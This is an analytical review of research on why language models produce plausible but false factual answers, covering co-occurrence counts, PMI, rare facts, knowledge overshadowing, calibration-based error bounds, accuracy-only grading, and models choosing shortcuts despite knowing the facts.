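Li and colleagues conclude that these models capture facts ineffectively because they rely most on the least useful words. The low score for knowledge-dependent words is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because a Wikipedia sentence often contains several clues. A model can recover the answer without the subject's name even if it normally uses that name. Nearby words also show grammatically what type of answer is missing, so any reader would struggle without them. The knowledge-dependent and highly co-occurring words overlapped by 44 percent, so the small gap between 0.159 and 0.178 can't separate the effect of knowledge from that of co-occurrence. Li and colleagues also changed only the input, not the training text, so their results show which words a model uses but not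 whether co-occurrence counts caused it to use them.

### Pointwise mutual information

To find highly co-occurring words, Li and colleagues used a measure based on pointwise mutual information (PMI). It compares how often two words appear together with how often they would do so by chance:

$$\text{PMI}(x, y) = \log \frac{P(x, y)}{P(x)\,P(y)} = \log \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y)}$$

A PMI of zero means the two words appear together as often as they would by chance. Li and colleagues used the ratio without the logarithm, which ranks words in the same order.

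Raw counts and PMI can favor different answers. Suppose that, of the documents that mention a certain musician, 20 percent also mention London and 2 percent mention Detroit. London's raw count is then ten times Detroit's. But if London appears in 10 percent of all documents and Detroit in only 0.5 percent, London is twice as common as usual in documents that mention the musician, and Detroit is four times as common. The PMI is 0.69 for London and 1.39 for Detroit. A model that relies on raw counts would favor London, partly because London is mentioned often in all documents, whereas a model that relies on PMI would favor Detroit.

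### Next-word models and the Pile

Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, tested three sizes of GPT-Neo and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. These next-word models were all trained on the Pile, a public, searchable collection of 800 gigabytes of text. For facts from LAMA, they counted how many documents in the Pile mention both the subject and each possible answer.

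A program that used only the counts, always choosing the candidate that shares the most documents with the subject, got about 60 percent of the questions right when the candidates were limited to objects of the relation. GPT-J did no better with the same candidates. As with Dufter and colleagues' nearest-neighbor search, the equal scores show that the test barely requires the relation, but not that GPT-J works the same way.

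Accuracy also rose with the share of documents about the subject that mention the correct answer. This held for every model size, even after fine-tuning. Kang and Choi found the same pattern in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although they had to use the Pile as a stand-in for those models' unpublished training text. But a model that learned facts properly would show this pattern too. Documents that mention Canada and Ottawa together often state that Ottawa is the capital, so a higher count also means more chances to learn the fact.

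GPT-J's mistakes are more informative. Some of them fit the co-occurrence explanation well:

| Fact asked for | GPT-J's answer | Documents shared with the subject | Correct answer | Documents shared with the subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of Bell Labs | Google | 5,167 | Nokia | 1,744 |
| Birthplace of Tim Mitchell | London | 246 | Detroit | 19 |
| Place of death of Yutaka Abe | Tokyo | 43 | Kyoto | 14 |
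| Country of origin of *La Promesse* | France | 3,420 | Belgium | 87 |

All four are relevant but false completions, and in each case the wrong answer shares more documents with the subject than the correct one does. This was true of 38 percent of GPT-J's mistakes overall. A preference for the highest count can't explain the other 62 percent, where the wrong answer shared no more documents with the subject than the correct one did.

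Kang and Choi also grouped the mistakes by how common the correct answer is in documents about the subject.

| Documents about the subject that mention the correct answer (average) | Documents that mention GPT-J's answer (average) | Mistakes where GPT-J's answer has the higher count |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 42% | 0% |
| 72% | 38% | 15% |
| 37% | 37% | 42% |
| 18% | 31% | 56% |
| 9% | 29% | 70% |
| 5% | 30% | 78% |
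| 2% | 26% | 85% |
| 1% | 26% | 95% |

Kang and Choi conclude that the bias is worse for rare facts, but much of the increase in the last column is automatic. When every document about the subject mentions the correct answer, no other answer can have a higher count, so the figure has to be 0 percent, but when almost none of them mention it, nearly any wrong answer that fits the topic will have a higher count. Measuring the bias itself would require knowing how often a wrong answer picked at random from the candidates has a higher count than the correct one, and they don't report this.

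The middle column avoids part of this problem. Even when the correct answer appears in only 1 percent of the documents about the subject, GPT-J's wrong answer appears in 26 percent of them on average. So its mistakes are often words that appear with the subject in the training text. Some may be common words, such as "London" and "France", that appear with many subjects. Raw counts can't separate these from words specifically associated with the subject.

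### Fine-tuning on debiased data

Kang and Choi then tried to weaken the bias. They fine-tuned GPT-J on part of LAMA after removing the facts whose objects appear most often with their subjects. They removed 10, 30 or 50 percent of the facts for each relation, or a random half for comparison.

If fine-tuning on easy facts with high co-occurrence counts encourages a model to follow the counts, leaving those facts out should help with rare facts in general. It helped only with rare facts that were in the fine-tuning data, and the model did worse on common ones. On new questions, this debiased model did about as well as a model fine-tuned with random facts removed, however often the subject and object appeared together.

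This result is weak evidence for or against co-occurrence counts causing the answers. The improvement on rare facts could come from the data alone, since the debiased set kept more of them. The failure on new questions doesn't rule out the counts as a cause, because fine-tuning left the Pile's influence on the model in place. Also, if GPT-J had never stored Tim Mitchell's birthplace, no selection of training facts could teach it where he was born.

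### Models with open training data

Since 2024, much of this research has used OLMo, a family of models whose developers also publish the training text. In *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025) used a 7-billion-parameter OLMo to trace false statements back to that text. Their measure extends PMI from pairs of words to phrases whose words need not be adjacent. It shows how much more often a false statement appears in the output when the prompt contains a certain phrase than it does in general.

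A search program looked for the words in a prompt most closely tied to a given false output. Those words were then kept while the rest of the prompt was replaced or rewritten, to see whether the model would give the same false output. With half of the original words kept, OLMo repeated the false output 42.5 percent of the time, compared with 27.5 percent when the best standard method chose the words. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the figures were 46.5 and 19.8 percent.

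For example, when asked to summarize a preprint from a link, GPT-4o described a different paper, the famous 2014 one about Adam, a method for training neural networks. It named the Adam paper again when fragments of the link appeared among random words or after a sentence about a cat jumping over the moon.

These tests change the prompt, so they are good evidence that certain words trigger certain errors, but the link to the training text is only a correlation. Sun and colleagues searched the roughly 400 million documents in OLMo's training text and measured, for each trigger, the share of documents containing it that also contained the false output. This share correlated at 0.72 with how reliably the trigger reproduced the error. The result supports co-occurrence as an explanation for false outputs in particular, because a correctly learned fact is a less obvious alternative explanation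 for them.

Besides providing a shortcut, frequent co-occurrence can help a model represent the relation itself. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) tested whether a simple linear formula could turn a model's internal representation of a subject into the object of a given relation. In OLMo and GPT-J, such formulas worked much better for relations whose subjects and objects often appear together. Once the average co-occurrence count for a relation passed a threshold, a good formula was very likely to exist, even early in training.

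The frequency of the subject also matters. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) trained several models further, including OLMo, on documents with updated facts. How often the subject had appeared in pretraining was the best predictor of whether a model learned the new fact, and no model learned the new facts about some rare subjects. A low subject-object count often means that the subject is rare, and this rarity can cause errors however the model uses co-occurrence.

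### Retraining on altered text

Studies of finished models broadly agree that BERT, GPT-J and OLMo are all more likely to give an answer that appears often with the subject or with other words in the prompt. They also agree that this leaves a lot unexplained, including BERT's false birthplaces and most of GPT-J's mistakes. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, cite similar findings about pretraining, where co-occurrence predicts which facts a model learns but does not fully account for them. All of these correlations are limited as evidence of causation, because text that mentions two names together more often usually also states the fact connecting them more often.

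Changing the training text avoids some of this difficulty. Oji and colleagues deleted sentences that named both the subject and the object, but this also deleted statements of the facts. Zhang, Li and Wu (*Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, 2024) kept the facts and varied how directly the fine-tuning text linked the two names. This changed whether models could tell "is" from "is not".

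A cleaner experiment on Canada's capital would add many sentences that mention Canada and Toronto together to the training data, leave every statement about the capital unchanged, and retrain the model. If the model's answer then changed from "Ottawa" to "Toronto", the higher co-occurrence count would be the cause.

In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of this kind for a simpler count, the number of times a single name appears. They asked models questions such as which country is larger, France or Brazil. Brazil is about 15 times as large, but the models' training text mentions France about three times as often. A model that picks the name it has seen more often will answer "France". This heuristic is useful in general because larger countries tend to get more mentions.

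Models with 163 million parameters were trained from scratch on ordinary text with varying shares of added sentences that state correct comparisons. When these sentences made up 0.1 percent of the text, the models first chose the more frequent name, then chose a name by its position in the question, and only later chose the correct answer. With 0.01 percent or none, they never reached the last phase. With 1 percent, they went straight from choosing the more frequent name to choosing the correct answer.

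The researchers tested whether the counts caused the first phase by changing them. In natural text, a few names are very common and most are rare. The researchers trained new models on passages selected so that all names appeared about equally often, and the preference for frequent names became much weaker. When the names were also evenly distributed in the added sentences, the preference almost disappeared and the models learned to answer correctly soonest. With the natural distribution, the preference faded during training but never vanished. Even late in training, accuracy was higher when the correct answer was the more frequent name.

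This is the most direct evidence that counts in the training text can cause a shortcut, though selecting different passages may have changed more than the counts. The task is also easier to solve by familiarity than a cloze prompt, because the question offers both possible answers. A preference for "France" over "Brazil" doesn't show that a model would choose "Toronto" because that word often appears with "Canada".

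The same phases appeared in the same order in OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters, although not every model went through all of them on every task. The team observed the phases in those models without altering the text. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) reported a similar shift when models learned to connect words with descriptions of a scene. Co-occurrence accounted for much of their early progress, but later improvements followed it less closely. BERT-like models may not reduce their reliance on co-occurrence in the same way, since the subject-object effect in the retrained RoBERTa leveled off and persisted through the end of training.

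## Why the wrong completion is usually a relevant one

Co-occurrence counts help explain why "Toronto" is a tempting answer, but the training text also links Canada with Ottawa, and it states that Ottawa is the capital. The usual explanation for why a relevant but false answer can still win combines four claims:

1. Models learn what type of answer a prompt calls for, so most of the probability goes to words of that type.
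2. Among those words, the ones with the strongest association to the prompt get the most probability.
3. The model's signal for the specific fact is weak if the fact was rare in training.
4. When that signal is too weak, the strongest associate wins.

### A worked example

Invented numbers show how these claims fit together. Suppose a model completes "The capital of Canada is" and considers only four cities. Each city $c$ has an association score $a_c$: 3 for Toronto, 2 for Vancouver, 1.5 for Ottawa and −1 for Lisbon. Ottawa also gets a fact signal $f$, which stands for whatever the model has stored about the capital. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

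$$p(\text{Ottawa}) = \frac{e^{1.5+f}}{e^{3} + e^{2} + e^{1.5+f} + e^{-1}}$$

| Fact signal $f$ | Toronto | Vancouver | Ottawa | Lisbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 23% | 14% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 21% | 21% | 1% |
| 1 | 50% | 18% | 30% | 1% |
| 1.5 | 42% | 15% | 42% | 1% |
| 3 | 17% | 6% | 76% | 0.3% |

The model ranks Ottawa above Toronto only when $f$ exceeds 1.5, the gap between their association scores. When $f$ is smaller, the model can have some information about the capital and still rank Toronto first.

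Toronto gets 72 percent of the probability that doesn't go to Ottawa, Vancouver 27 percent and Lisbon 1 percent, whatever the value of $f$. In this example, the fact signal affects how often the model is wrong and the associations determine which wrong answer it gives, so a better model would make fewer mistakes, but they would be just as relevant.

A real network doesn't store association and fact as two separate numbers, so the example can't show that the explanation is true, and each claim still needs its own evidence.

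### The right type of answer

The first claim has the most support. A model learns from thousands of sentences in its training text that a date follows "was born on", but perhaps only one sentence gives a particular person's birthday. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) draws this contrast between recurring regularities, such as grammar, and one-off details.

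Kalai and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday as a day and month, but only if it knew the date. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three are dates, but all are wrong, because his birthday is in autumn. When asked for the title of his dissertation, three chatbots each invented a different but plausible computer science title, including "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning".

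Their 2026 paper includes a question about what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and Claude named an investment fund whose initials don't match. All three gave the right type of answer, but on topics unrelated to one another. The explanation predicts this, because an unfamiliar string of letters has no strong associate to keep the answers on one topic.

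An association can also override part of the expected answer type. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that named Kim Jong Un when asked for a famous singer in North Korea. The answer is a person from the right country, but he is a politician. So the expected type seems to be one more influence on the candidates' scores, which a strong enough association can outweigh, rather than a fixed filter that models apply before ranking.

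### The computer scientist and the ACM

In support of the second claim, Kang and Choi found that GPT-J's wrong answers often appear with the subject in more documents than the correct answers do. The strongest association can also be with another part of the question. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a SimpleQA question about which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Vikram Adve in 2020. The correct answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, but the model answered "Association for Computing Machinery" (ACM), the main professional society for computer scientists.

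The team measured the association between two names with Jaccard similarity, which is the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both names divided by the number that mention at least one.

| Answer | Similarity to "computer scientist" | Similarity to "Sarita Vikram Adve" |
|---|---|---|
| Association for Computing Machinery (the model's answer) | 0.0785 | 0.0006 |
| American Academy of Arts and Sciences (correct) | 0.0099 | 0.0002 |

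The ACM is about eight times as similar to "computer scientist" as the American Academy is. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model relied on the link between computer scientists and the ACM, even though it had very likely seen the correct fact, which is on Adve's Wikipedia page.

The second column is less informative than it looks because few articles mention Adve, so the denominator is almost entirely the number of articles that mention the society. If three times as many articles mention the American Academy as the ACM, the similarities would differ by a factor of three even if Adve appeared equally often with both. The case also doesn't show that the model had stored the election. It may have been trained on the page without retaining that fact, in which case the ACM was a reasonable guess.

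### Rare facts

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) tested the third claim in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* by comparing models' answers with the public text the models were trained on. For each question in the quiz dataset TriviaQA, they counted the documents that mention both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about Dante's birthplace. BLOOM, a 2022 model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25 percent of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents and more than 55 percent when there were around 10,000.

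On another dataset, Natural Questions, questions about obscure subjects weren't harder for people who had the necessary Wikipedia text in front of them. People were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. This shows that those questions were clear, but doesn't show that anyone could easily answer them from memory.

Retraining provides stronger evidence. The team trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without any of the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell considerably on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but changed little on those that had few, which the first model mostly got wrong anyway. So the documents helped the model answer, but it is less clear how, because a manual check of 300 of them found that only a third contained enough information to answer the question. Deleting the documents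 therefore removed both statements of the fact and bare co-occurrences.

Mallen and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, found a similar pattern using Wikipedia page views to measure popularity. They built PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions covering 16 relations, and tested ten models on it. Larger models outperformed smaller ones mainly on popular subjects. On the 4,000 least popular questions, GPT-Neo models with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters scored 15 and 16 percent, and the much larger GPT-3 scored 19 percent. *Head-to-Tail* (2023) reported that GPT-4's accuracy also declined from popular to obscure subjects.

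Some relations in PopQA didn't follow this pattern. Models answered questions about a subject's country accurately even when the subject was obscure, which Mallen and colleagues attribute to clues in the names. When a relation had few possible answers, models often gave the most common one, such as red for a color. Such guesses are right often enough that accuracy overstates how well the models recall the facts.

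Current models have stored many more rare facts, but they still have trouble recalling them. Calderon and colleagues found that Gemini-3-Pro could supply 99.5 percent of facts from the most popular fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5 percent from the least popular fifth when shown the passage leading up to each fact. Without the passage, and without reasoning first, it consistently recalled 84.6 percent of the popular facts it had stored but only 63.3 percent of the rare ones. The third claim therefore still holds for direct answers, but rarity now seems to affect recall more than storage. These facts are all on Wikipedia, so the results may not apply to more obscure ones.

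### Overshadowing by a more common fact

A model can also replace a rare fact with a more common one that resembles it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) call this knowledge overshadowing in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*. When a prompt contains several conditions, the answer may fit the dominant ones and ignore the others. For example, a model asked to name a North Korean singer may answer "Kim Jong Un". Models made such errors even when their training text contained only true statements, because they combined parts of different facts into a false one.

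In their 2025 paper, Zhang and colleagues measured the effect with pairs of statements that share most of their words, such as "Happy New Year" and "Happy Groundhog Day". Let $m$ be the number of training examples of the common statement and $n$ the number of examples of the rare one. Overshadowing occurs when the model completes "Happy Groundhog" with "Year". The team divided the rate of this error by the rate at which the model correctly completed the common statement. They trained models from scratch on random sequences of tokens, so that nothing but the counts favored one answer, and found that this relative error rate $R$ followed a logarithmic law:

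$$R = \alpha \log\left(\frac{m/n}{P_c}\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $P_c$ are constants fitted to the results. Each doubling of the ratio raises the error rate by the same amount, so going from 2:1 to 4:1 raises it as much as going from 50:1 to 100:1. The error rate also rose when the distinguishing words made up a smaller part of the prompt. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", for example, only "singer" distinguishes the prompt from others about famous North Koreans.

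A model that completely ignored the distinguishing word and matched the training frequencies would give the common answer with probability $m/(m+n)$, which is 67 percent when $m:n$ is 2:1 and 99 percent when it is 100:1. Overshadowing can be seen as a partial version of this, in which the distinguishing word has some influence but not enough. In the worked example, overshadowing corresponds to a positive $f$ below 1.5.

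These experiments are good evidence that an imbalance in true statements is enough to produce false ones. They don't show whether the model had stored the rare statement, because a model that never learned it and one that learned it but still gives the common answer can have the same error rate.

The finding that common facts overshadow rare ones more in larger models may not carry over to ordinary text, because the comparison used small artificial datasets and mixed several model families. Calderon and colleagues found that the share of Wikipedia facts a model hadn't stored fell from 85 percent for the smallest Gemma 3 model to 23 percent for the largest.

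### Errors from good prediction

The main rival explanation, which doesn't require associations, is that a model can produce falsehoods because it predicts text well. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) argues this for facts that follow no pattern, such as what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday.

The argument depends on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days for which she predicts a 30 percent chance of rain. Similarly, a language model is calibrated if the statements it produces with a given probability appear in real text about that often. Pretraining encourages this, since a model can usually lower its loss by correcting probabilities that are systematically too high or too low.

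Suppose half of the training documents each state a fact that appears nowhere else. By the Good-Turing estimate, about half of new documents would then also state facts absent from the training data. A calibrated model must therefore give about half of its probability to statements it wasn't trained on. It can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and many more are false, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods.

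The 2026 paper by Kalai and colleagues extends this argument to models that answer prompts and can say "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99 percent, the error rate satisfies

$$\text{err} \ge sr - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

The singleton rate $sr$ is the share of the $N$ training examples that contain the training data's only answer to their prompt. $|E_c|$ is the number of possible wrong answers to prompt $c$, which is 364 for a birthday, and $\delta$ measures how far the model is from being calibrated. With 100 million training examples and a singleton rate of 20 percent, the error rate for birthdays must be at least 18 percent minus $\delta$. The paper also proves that a calibrated model can come close to this limit, with an error rate of about 20 percent in this case.

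The bound depends on strong assumptions, including that each correct answer is drawn at random from equally likely possibilities. *Innovation* (2026) notes that one of Kalai and Vempala's original bounds becomes vacuous when the training text is too large relative to the number of possible unseen statements, although a further assumption avoids this. The argument applies to pretrained models, but later training can reduce errors by making a model less calibrated.

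If all answers are equally likely, none is more relevant than another, so the bound explains why models make mistakes but not why those mistakes are relevant. The same reasoning does predict relevant mistakes when facts follow patterns, as when an Italian name makes Rome the best guess for a birthplace. In such cases, a good predictor that lacks a fact uses a surface heuristic to guess it, so the two explanations agree.

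They differ over facts that appear many times. For capitals, the singleton rate is close to zero, so the bound gives no reason to expect errors, and Kalai and colleagues note that models rarely get capitals wrong. "Toronto" is therefore a convenient illustration but not a typical mistake for a current model. Book and article references are harder to explain, because models have frequently invented them even though the training text often repeats real ones. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a network may represent such facts poorly, in which case weak recall and overshadowing could also contribute to the errors.

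### Grading that rewards a guess

Calibration doesn't explain why an assistant states a guess instead of admitting that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers test models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20 percent chance of being right therefore earns 0.2 points on average, while declining to answer earns nothing. If tests deducted a point for a wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.6 points on average. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined in 2025, nine gave no credit for declining to answer and one gave partial credit.

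A 2026 experiment showed how accuracy scores can discourage a method that reduces errors. Four models answered each SimpleQA question twice and declined to give a final answer if they judged the two answers inconsistent. The shares of wrong answers in the table are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Correct, one answer | Correct, with consistency check | Wrong, one answer | Wrong, with consistency check |
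|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers for three of the models and a third for Claude Opus 4.5, but it lowered accuracy for all four, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. This shows that the incentive exists, but not how much it has affected the training of actual models. The incentive also can't explain BERT's errors, because BERT had no way to decline to answer.

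The results also suggest that many wrong answers on SimpleQA are guesses that change from one attempt to the next. The wrong answers that passed the check are more likely to come from a heuristic, because a strong association should produce the same wrong answer each time. Some may have passed by chance, though, especially on questions with few plausible answers.

### Falsehoods copied from the training text

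A model may produce some false completions because it has learned the false statement itself, without guessing or using a heuristic. Kalai and Vempala cite earlier work that calls these "imitative falsehoods". Kalai and colleagues (2025) list copied errors among the causes of hallucination and add that training after pretraining reduces some of them, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

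Copied falsehoods tend to be relevant because people's mistakes are. Someone who is wrong about Canada's capital is much more likely to write "Toronto" than "Lisbon", perhaps misled by the same associations that mislead a model. A web page with this error also adds to the co-occurrence count for Canada and Toronto.

A false completion alone doesn't show what caused it. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) illustrates factual errors with a model that names Jeddah as the capital of Saudi Arabia. Such a model might have copied the claim from its training data, associated the country with one of its large cities, or guessed. Copying can't explain all false completions, because models in Zhang and colleagues' experiments produced them even when all the training statements were true.

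### Telling the causes apart

Distinguishing these causes requires evidence beyond the wrong answer.

| Evidence | Guess without the fact | Stored fact overridden | Copied falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| True statement in the training text | Absent or rare | Present, often many times | Absent, or outweighed by the false one |
| False statement in the training text | Not needed | Not needed | Present |
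| Answers to other wordings or with more context | No better than a guess | Often correct | Often the same false answer |
| Effect of weakening the competing association | Another wrong answer is likely | The correct answer is likely | Little change if the model memorized the false statement |

Wang and colleagues show why high confidence is poor evidence that a model isn't guessing. They trained small models on profiles of invented people and linked surnames to attributes such as birthplace. With probability $\rho$, the surname determined the attribute, and otherwise the attribute was random. They then tested whether standard detectors could separate answers about people in the training text from answers about new people with the same first names and surnames but different middle names. The detectors used signals such as the probability of the answer or the network's internal activity. Some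 worked well when $\rho$ was 0, but their performance dropped sharply as $\rho$ rose to 0.9.

The detectors failed because they relied on the model having lower confidence about people who weren't in its training data. A strong correlation between surname and birthplace raises its confidence about those people too. A proof for a simplified type of model shows that any version that generalizes well will learn strong correlations like this one, so no confidence threshold can catch the resulting errors.

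As with other name cues, this confidence can be justified. In the study, every answer about an invented person counts as a hallucination, but if surnames predict birthplaces 90 percent of the time, most guesses based on real people's surnames would be right.

The models also made almost no false statements about people they had been trained on, even when the correlation was strong. After learning to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar people, they either answered correctly or declined, although they declined too often. In this experiment, the models used surnames to guess missing facts but rarely to override stored ones. However, each person had appeared in 50 differently worded profiles, and a fact that appeared only once or twice might have been easier to override.

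The detectors had similar trouble with real questions from SimpleQA. For two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, most detectors did barely better than chance when the question and the model's answer were most strongly associated. GPT-5 and other models also gave more consistent answers, and reported more confidence in them, when the association was stronger. Part of that increase may come from correct answers, which the comparison seems to include and which are often closely associated with their questions.

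Another approach is to check whether a model's less likely answers include the correct one. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, collected 128 answers to each question from three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers to other questions, and removed any test question about a fact in the training set. The table covers questions for which the models' most likely answer was originally wrong.

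| Correct answers among the 128 | Questions answered correctly after training |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6–13% |
| 9–16 | about 52% |
| 65 or more | about 84% |

A correct answer among the 128 doesn't prove that the model knows the fact, since in the worked example a model with no fact signal would still answer "Ottawa" in about 18 of 128 attempts. But if the training had only made the model more likely to give its most common answer, it would have strengthened "Toronto". The change from wrong answers to correct ones suggests that the models had some information about these facts, which the training made easier to use. Some of the improvement may also have come from learning what kind of answer the questions required.

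Before this training, choosing the most common of 32 answers helped only slightly, so the models' wrong answers weren't just unlucky samples. The training produced no meaningful improvement on SimpleQA, where the models had rarely been right. Many of those errors probably occurred because the models lacked the facts. On easier questions, many of the errors that the training fixed look more like cases where the model had stored the fact but assigned a higher probability to a wrong answer.

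## When a model knows the fact and still follows the shortcut

Asking the model for the facts separately can rule out ignorance as the cause of a wrong answer. If it gives the right lengths for the Danube and the Nile but names the Danube as the longer river, it had the knowledge it needed and didn't use it.

### Which river is longer?

In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) put such questions to ten open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The questions covered ten attributes, including the length of rivers, the population of cities and the heat of chili peppers. Each pair of names appeared in 12 prompts, using six wordings with the names in both orders. Half of the wordings asked for the smaller item. The team also asked for each item's value in three wordings and kept the answer the model was most confident in.

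The models would have been right considerably more often if they had chosen by comparing the numbers they stated. The smallest models' choices were barely better than chance. Larger models chose better, but not always because their numbers were more accurate. Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B gave more accurate numbers than some much larger models but still made worse choices.

Part of this gap may come from how the team processed the answers. When a response contained several numbers, the program kept the one closest to the correct value, which makes the models look more knowledgeable than they are. The team also left out cases where Llama 3 8B gave no usable number, which were 11 percent of cases on average and nearly half for one attribute.

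### Order, popularity and association

Lehmann and colleagues tested three cues that might have influenced the choices. One is the order of the two names in the question. Another is popularity, measured by page views, since famous mountains tend to be tall. The last is semantic co-occurrence, which they estimated with word vectors by checking whether a name is closer to words like "highest" or words like "lowest". This cue wrongly favors Mount Scenery (887 meters) over Half Dome (2,693 meters).

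Cues often point to the right answer, so a model that knows the facts can look as if it follows them. The more popular country has the larger population in 68 percent of the pairs, for example. The team therefore selected a balanced set of questions in which each cue favored the right answer exactly half the time, independently of the others. For each cue they calculated a risk ratio:

$$RR = \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{cue favors the right answer})}{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{cue favors the wrong answer})}$$

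A ratio of 1 means the cue makes no difference. For order, the ratio compares the position a model prefers with the other position.

| Influence on the choice | Risk ratio |
|---|---|
| Order of mention | Largest of the three cues in every model, almost 2 for Qwen3-1.7B |
| Popularity | About 1.1 to 1.25 |
| Semantic co-occurrence | About 1.05 to 1.15 |
| The model's own stated numbers | Grows with size, to about 1.5 in the largest models |

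Qwen3-1.7B was almost twice as likely to be right when the correct name was in its preferred position. Co-occurrence had the weakest effect, but it was estimated from word vectors, which are only a rough substitute for counts in the training text, so the true effect may be larger.

### Predicting a model's choices without its knowledge

The team then trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to predict which name each language model would choose. Its only inputs were which name in each pair was more popular and which was closer to the words for large values, though it could also learn a general preference for the first or second name. It predicted the smaller models' choices better than those models' own stated numbers did, but the stated numbers became more predictive for larger models.

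| Model | Choices that the regression predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 59% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 69% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 70% |
| Qwen3-8B | 66% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 65% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65% |

The 65 percent for Qwen3-32B is weak evidence that it uses shortcuts. In pairs of chemical elements, the less popular one has the higher atomic number 76 percent of the time. A regression that learned this pattern would predict 76 percent of a perfect model's choices, and the actual regression predicted 75 percent of Qwen3-32B's. Across all ten attributes, using whichever of the two cues works better for each would predict about 62 percent of a perfect model's choices. The regression's success with the smallest models is stronger evidence, because those models were wrong so often that knowledge explains little of that success.

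Reversing the names provides more direct evidence. The team took questions on which the model's choice, its numbers and the regression all agreed, then swapped only the two names. Smaller and mid-sized models often switched their answers to follow the order, while larger models more often kept them.

Lehmann and colleagues conclude that models with 32 billion parameters rely on their numbers when those numbers are more reliable, and that models with 7 to 8 billion don't make this distinction. In the largest models, the gap between the two stated numbers was about 0.79 standard deviations larger when the choice followed the numbers than when it followed the cues. In the smallest models, the difference was 0.04. The largest models also tended to follow the cues when their numbers were inaccurate or varied with the wording.

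The team describes this as choosing between strategies, but a simpler process would produce the same behavior. If a model added up the evidence from its numbers and the cues, only a large gap between the numbers would outweigh the cues. Larger models might just give the numbers more weight.

Letting the three Qwen3 models reason before answering raised their accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points. Their choices also matched their stated numbers more often, by about the same amount, but still far from always. In many of the explanations the team read, the model seemed to choose an answer first and then produce numbers to justify it.

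An answer that contradicts the model's stated numbers isn't always a failure, however. When asked directly, Qwen3-32B put Mount Davis at 2,160 meters and Grand Colombier at 1,686. While reasoning about which was lower, it gave heights of 1,482 and 1,547 meters and correctly chose Mount Davis, whose real height is 979 meters. That answer counts as inconsistent with the first pair of heights, even though reasoning had made them more accurate.

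### Two similar scientists

In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on commercial models and distinguished two kinds of bias. In task-retrieval bias, a strong association between a person and an achievement outweighs a condition that rules the person out. In key-selection bias, a model responds to a prominent but less important part of the prompt.

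For task-retrieval bias, they wrote 2,925 questions about pairs of scientists with similar careers. Each question describes someone who could be either scientist, then adds a fact that excludes one of them. One question describes a theoretical physicist who gave the Gibbs Lecture and was a Foreign Member of the Royal Society, but never won the Nobel Prize in Physics. The options are Albert Einstein and Edward Witten, and the answer is Witten because Einstein won the prize. In separate conversations, the team asked whether Einstein won the prize and whether Witten did.

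| Model and setting | Chose the wrong scientist | Got both separate facts right | Error rate when both facts were right | Share of all errors made with both facts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.9% | 76.3% | 19.0% | 60.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.2% | 86.3% | 2.6% | 36.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2% | 59.5% | 34.5% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.6% | 79.3% | 6.0% | 45.3% |
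| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low thinking | 2.5% | 97.1% | 2.0% | 78.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high thinking | 3.1% | 97.7% | 2.6% | 80.4% |
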